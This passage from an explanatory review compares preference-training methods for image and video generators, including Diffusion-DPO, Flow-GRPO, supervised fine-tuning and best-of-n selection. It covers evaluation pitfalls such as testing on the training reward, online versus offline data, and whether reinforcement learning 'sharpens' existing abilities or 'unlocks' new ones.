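On HunyuanVideo-1.5, this raised the VBench-2.0 score to 57.69, compared with 54.54 for GRPO with the same questions and judge. Shuffling the locations lowered it to 53.70. Evaluators preferred the new method's clips in 36% of comparisons and GRPO's in 23%, and the rest were ties. Both runs used the same reward, so part of GRPO's weakness on video seems to come from spreading one score evenly over the whole clip rather than from the score itself.

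### What company researchers report

Large video developers mix these approaches in their research. Zhu and colleagues, at Alibaba, combine supervised fine-tuning, a learned ranker and human-labelled pairs. Du and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, combine real clips with DPO and a supervised term. Both are research papers, not technical reports on commercial products. The ByteDance team worked on the open Wan2.1, so its results don't reveal how the company trains its own Seedance models. Some developers of large models also use reinforcement learning, as in LongCat-Video.

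Results from Alibaba and ByteDance seem to conflict on whether human labels help. Training on labelled pairs sharply reduced distortion at Alibaba, but at ByteDance the trained model scored below the original on four of six VBench measures. The difference probably comes from the pairs. Zhu et al. chose pairs with a clean winner and a visibly distorted loser, while only about a tenth of the pairs Du et al. collected were of this kind.

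## What do controlled comparisons show?

As with the results from Alibaba and ByteDance, scores from different papers on image training are hard to compare. The papers differ in the starting model, the test prompts, the use of guidance and the amount of training, and any of these can change a score as much as the training method does.

Even before preference training, Stable Diffusion 1.5 gets different average ImageReward scores in different papers. The score is −0.12 in the DMPO paper, 0.05 in tests by Hu and colleagues, 0.16 in the RealAlign paper and 0.82 in the SPIN-Diffusion paper, which kept the best of five images. In Hu's tests, switching from Pick-a-Pic prompts to another standard set, PartiPrompts, raised the score from 0.05 to 0.19, which is higher than the 0.13 that the DMPO paper reports for the same model after training with Diffusion-DPO.

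### When the test overlaps with the training

A comparison that scores every method on the same measure is still biased if one of them trained on that measure. *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) uses PickScore and CLIP as both rewards and tests, and *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) does the same with HPSv3. A high score on such a measure shows that training achieved its objective, but people may not like the images any better. Testing on the reward also favours reinforcement learning over Diffusion-DPO, which never trains on the score.

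Diffusion-DPO has an advantage when PickScore is the evaluation metric, because both are usually trained on preference pairs from Pick-a-Pic. HPSv2 is a somewhat more independent test of models trained on those pairs.

Both reinforcement learning papers also report ImageReward, which neither used as a reward. This is a better test than scoring with the training reward, but reward models trained on similar human choices can miss the same faults. When Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, the separate quality scores stayed high even though different random seeds produced nearly identical pictures. Those scores rate one image at a time, so they can't detect a loss of variety.

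A fair test of the two main approaches would start from the same generator and human labels. One method would train on the labels directly, while the other would use them to train a reward model. Both would get the same tuning effort and the same computing time, including the time needed to train the reward model and generate samples. The test would use the same prompts, guidance and number of denoising steps for both, and a judge, preferably human, that neither method had trained on. Because training is partly random, each method would also need several runs.

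Comparisons between methods of the same kind meet many of these conditions. *Precise* (2026) keeps Flow-GRPO's training procedure and prompts and changes only the sampler and its exploration setting. It uses no guidance in training or testing, and adds three evaluation measures that it did not use as rewards.

*ToPO* (2026) compares a new preference method with Diffusion-DPO in three matched pairs of training runs. Both runs in a pair start from the same model, use the same data in the same order, and make 500 updates with the same batch size, optimiser, learning rates and β. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the new method did better on average on all five measures. On SDXL, it did better on three, while Diffusion-DPO did better on PickScore and the aesthetic score. The winner can therefore depend on the measure even when the runs are closely matched. Using the same β may also be unfair, since the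 best value can differ between methods.

### Fresh or fixed images?

Hu and colleagues compared online and offline versions of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The offline versions used the existing images in Pick-a-Pic, and the online versions used new images from the policy. The table shows how often the trained model's image scored higher than the original model's on Pick-a-Pic test prompts.

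| Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, online | 40% | 47% | 55% | 53% | 59% | 51% |
| SFT, offline | 73% | 81% | 56% | 75% | 72% | 71% |
| DPO, online | 77% | 82% | 60% | 81% | 73% | 75% |
| DPO, offline | 73% | 70% | 57% | 62% | 63% | 65% |

Training on fresh images from the policy instead of Pick-a-Pic made supervised fine-tuning worse by 20 percentage points on average and DPO better by 10. Hu and co-authors attribute the decline in supervised fine-tuning to image quality, since the winners in Pick-a-Pic are generally better pictures than the policy's own ten-step images. They attribute DPO's improvement to the fresh pairs better matching what the policy currently produces.

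They also write that offline fine-tuning does worse than preference optimisation, but in their results it beats offline DPO on four of the five measures, although by only a tenth of a point on PickScore. That result agrees with the earlier comparisons on the same generator, in which imitating Pick-a-Pic's preferred images did better than Diffusion-DPO.

The experiment is weaker evidence for fresh images than the table suggests, because the source of the preference labels also changed. Volunteers chose the offline winners, while the online winners were chosen with the same five models used to score the results. The online pairs also had a larger contrast, because each paired the best and worst of eight images. Online DPO led offline DPO by 19 points on ImageReward but only 4 on PickScore, the one measure trained on Pick-a-Pic choices, as one would expect if each version did relatively well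 on the kind of judgements it was trained on. Relabelling the Pick-a-Pic pairs with the five models would have helped to separate the effect of the labels from that of the images.

The offline results also cover only one small, old generator, which can improve a lot by imitating newer ones. Hu's team tested only online methods on SDXL. Two other teams found that training SDXL on the winning images from Pick-a-Pic lowered its ImageReward score or barely raised it, so the advantage of offline fine-tuning may well disappear on stronger models.

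In the original Flow-GRPO experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, every method used the same reward and the same number of images per group, but a different update rule. The offline versions always took images from the original model, while the online versions updated the image-generating model every 40 steps. Online DPO again beat offline DPO, which is better evidence that training on newly generated images helps. Flow-GRPO beat both. But the experiments tested only how well each method raised a given reward, and none of the methods learned directly from human labels.

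### Training compared with choosing the best sample

A higher benchmark score can mean that a model has gained a new ability, or that it now does on the first attempt what it used to do once in several attempts. In the second case, a user could get much the same result from the original model by generating several images and keeping the best.

In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) separated these possibilities for Flow-GRPO by comparing Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the public version trained with Flow-GRPO on GenEval-style prompts. Each model generated 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 official prompts, none of which had appeared in training. Both models used the same 32 random seeds, sampler, guidance and number of steps.

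An image counted as a success only if it met every requirement in the prompt and contained exactly the requested number of each object. The success rate rose from 51% to 91%. Under GenEval's official rule, which allows extra objects, the same images scored 64% and 94%, so the choice of rule alone changed the original model's score by 13 points.

To estimate the value of extra attempts, suppose that m of a prompt's n images are correct. The chance that k images chosen at random include at least one correct image is

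pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 8 of 32 images are correct, a single image succeeds 25% of the time, but a set of four contains a success 70% of the time. The last column of the table shows how many images from the original model it takes to match the success rate of one image from the trained model.

| Skill | Original, 1 image | Original, 32 images | Trained, 1 image | Trained, 32 images | Original images needed to match 1 trained |
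|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 96% | 89% | 97% | 5 |
| Colours of two objects | 37% | 90% | 79% | 98% | 8 |
| Spatial relations | 16% | 69% | 94% | 100% | More than 128 |
| All prompts | 51% | 92% | 91% | 99% | 31 |

On the first four skills, training improved results about as much as choosing among 4 to 10 images. Zhang and Liu call this "sharpening". The original model could solve 347 of the 353 prompts for these skills within 32 attempts, so there was little room to show new ability. The average of 31 images for the whole benchmark is misleading, because five of the skills need 10 or fewer and spatial relations need more than 128.

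Choosing the best of eight images with the GenEval detector would recover 90% of the gain on the five skills other than spatial relations, but only 41% on spatial relations. Selection requires generating and checking eight images for every request, whereas training is done once. Selection is still a useful baseline for any method whose reward is available when the model is in use.

Training also reduced variety. The average distance between images for the same prompt, as measured by a vision network, fell by a third. Part of this fall is harmless, because images can get a prompt wrong in many ways and fewer errors mean less variety. But the trained model also tended to repeat one layout when a prompt described a spatial relation.

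### Why spatial relations improved so much

Spatial relations behaved differently from the other skills. On 31 of the 100 relation prompts, the original model failed all 32 attempts per prompt, but the trained model succeeded 93% of the time. For "a dog right of a tie", the original model usually drew a dog wearing a tie. The detector found both objects in 30 of the 32 images, but never in the requested arrangement.

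Zhang and Liu then drew 128 images from the original model for every relation prompt. At least one was correct for 89% of the prompts, while the trained model had a 94% success rate with a single image. On the 31 hardest prompts, among images that contained both objects, the original model arranged them correctly in 5% and the trained model in 98%. So large a change would be hard to explain if training only made rare successes more common on each prompt separately.

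GRPO learns only from differences within a group of images. If each image has a probability p of success, the chance that a group of G contains no success is (1 − p)ᴳ. With G = 24, this is about 29% for p = 0.05 and 79% for p = 0.01. A group with no success can still teach the model to draw both objects, because the reward gives partial credit for that, but it contains no example of the right arrangement. Flow-GRPO also fixes the amount of noise that the sampler adds, so the model cannot widen its search on a difficult prompt.

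Zhang and Liu propose that a model can improve on hard prompts by learning from its successes on other prompts, an effect they call "unlocking". The network uses the same weights for all prompts. If it fails on many of them for one reason, such as attending too little to the words "left of", an update that corrects this on an easy prompt should also help on a hard one. Relation prompts made up 41% of the training samples, so the model had many chances to learn the correction.

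By this reasoning, a fault specific to one phrase should persist, and some did. The original model draws "a purple bear" as a toy, which the detector classifies as a teddy bear, and the trained model still did so on every attempt. A version trained without the KL penalty drew an animal and passed every time. But its images all had a similar pale background, and its success rate fell by more than ten points on ten prompts, while the version trained with the penalty had a drop that large on one prompt.

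Zhang and Liu also ran their own training on relation prompts alone, leaving out 20 of the 80 object types. After 26,000 images, the success rate on prompts with two familiar objects had risen only from 17% to 24%, and the rate on prompts the original model had never solved was still just 3%. After 78,000 images, these rates were 53% and 45%. When neither object had appeared in training, they were 40% and 14%. The new ability therefore emerged late and carried over only partly to unfamiliar objects. An early rise in reward may show only that the model is succeeding more often on prompts it could already solve.

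These results fit the proposed explanation, but Zhang and Liu did not measure whether updates from different prompts push the weights in the same direction. The training experiment used one run per setting. The main study covers one generator and one algorithm, and its only measure of results is the detector that also supplied Flow-GRPO's reward. No similar study appears to exist for a model trained on fixed human-labelled pairs, so it is unknown whether Diffusion-DPO can produce this kind of unlocking.

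### What people have compared

An earlier test, reported in an appendix to the ImageReward paper, did use human judges to compare training with selection. Xu and colleagues generated 64 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and kept the one with the highest reward-model score. They also trained the same generator on the same reward models using ReFL, their gradient-based method. The table shows how often annotators preferred each method's images to ordinary images from the original model, on prompts from real users.

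| Reward model | Best of 64 images | Training with ReFL |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 67% | 53% |
| PickScore | 72% | 57% |
| ImageReward | 73% | 58% |

Selection won by about 15 points with every reward model, and the results on a second set of prompts were similar. One reason may be that selection limits the harm from reward errors. In the earlier worked example, the generator drew the overrated three-armed figure once in a thousand tries. The figure would therefore appear in about 6% of sets of 64, and selection could choose it at most that often. At the training optimum with β = 1, it made up 52% of the output.

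But ReFL may not have trained for long enough. Selection with ImageReward raised the average ImageReward score from 0.11 to 1.34, while training raised it only to 0.61. This test also dates from 2023, and newer training methods might do better.

Few studies have used human evaluators to compare the two main approaches. The closest is the study described earlier, in which evaluators preferred SPO to Diffusion-DPO on SDXL. Both methods relied on Pick-a-Pic labels, so the result favours using a learned judge on fresh samples over training directly on the labelled pairs. But SPO's advantage may come partly from its step-by-step comparisons, and SPO uses a preference loss rather than a policy gradient.

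No published study appears to have used human raters to compare policy-gradient training with Diffusion-DPO on the same image generator and human labels. For video, *Diffusion-DRF* compared Flow-GRPO with Flow-DPO using only an automatic benchmark, on which the two scored almost the same.

Most human studies compare methods of the same kind. Kim and colleagues trained SDXL on Pick-a-Pic with both Diffusion-DPO and a version of their own method, DDSPO. Evaluators preferred DDSPO overall in 42.9% of judgements and Diffusion-DPO in 36.0%, a difference Kim's team calls modest. In a study of SDXL that also included Diffusion-DPO and the original model, Wang and colleagues report that people preferred images from their method, APO, in 78% of comparisons for realism and 76% for aesthetic quality. Both results concern better ways to use fixed pairs, so they don't show how such methods compare with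 reinforcement learning.

### A hint from language models

A fairer comparison exists for language models. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets, using the same pairs to train PPO's reward model. Across 11 benchmarks, PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. Its largest gain was 2.9 points in coding, but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. The choice of dataset mattered much more than the choice of method, with DPO's average score ranging from 54.7 to 61.0.

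Fresh samples may not fully explain the advantage of online training. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compares ordinary DPO with an iterative version that trains a separate preference model on the original pairs and uses it to label new replies. To control the labels, the study uses a larger reward model in place of the human judge.

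Iterative DPO outperformed offline training, although both started with the same pairs. But the separate preference model was more accurate at judging new replies than the implicit reward in the DPO-trained model. When the team used the preference model's predicted probabilities as labels for the original pairs, offline training performed about as well as iterative DPO and took 42% less time. Part of online DPO's lead in Hu's image experiment could likewise come from the judge.

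These results may not carry over to images. Diffusion-DPO relies on approximations that DPO for language models does not need, so offline training could fall further behind for images than it does for text. On the other hand, the blind spots of image reward models would weaken reinforcement learning.
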